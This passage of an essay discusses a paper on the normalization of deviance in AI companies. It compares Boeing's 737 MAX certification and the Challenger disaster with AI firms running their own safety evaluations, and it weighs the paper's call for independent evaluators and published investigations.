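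Other authors compare the organisations instead of the machines, which avoids the problem that MCAS was so simple. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites the crashes to argue that safety depends on management and governance as well as technology. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, September 2026) develops this into a warning about AI companies. *Normalization of deviance* means coming to accept an unsafe practice because it has not yet caused a disaster. The paper identifies four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, organisational barriers that keep safety information from decision-makers, and weakening independent oversight.

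The MAX is the paper's main example of weak oversight, because Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the FAA. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in AI companies that write, carry out and enforce their own safety evaluations. They recommend outside evaluators with independent funding, and investigations modelled on the NTSB's, whose findings are published in full.

The parallel in oversight is convincing, but MCAS fits the idea of normalised deviance less well than the space shuttle *Challenger*, which the paper also discusses. NASA's engineers repeatedly saw damage to the shuttle's seals and came to accept it. MCAS had been in airline service for less than two years before the Lion Air crash, and Boeing's false confidence came mainly from untested assumptions about pilots. The period between the two crashes fits the theory better, since the FAA knew about the fault and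 let the aircraft keep flying. Barkett and colleagues also chose their cases from well-documented disasters, and acknowledge that these show how such failures develop but not how often they occur.
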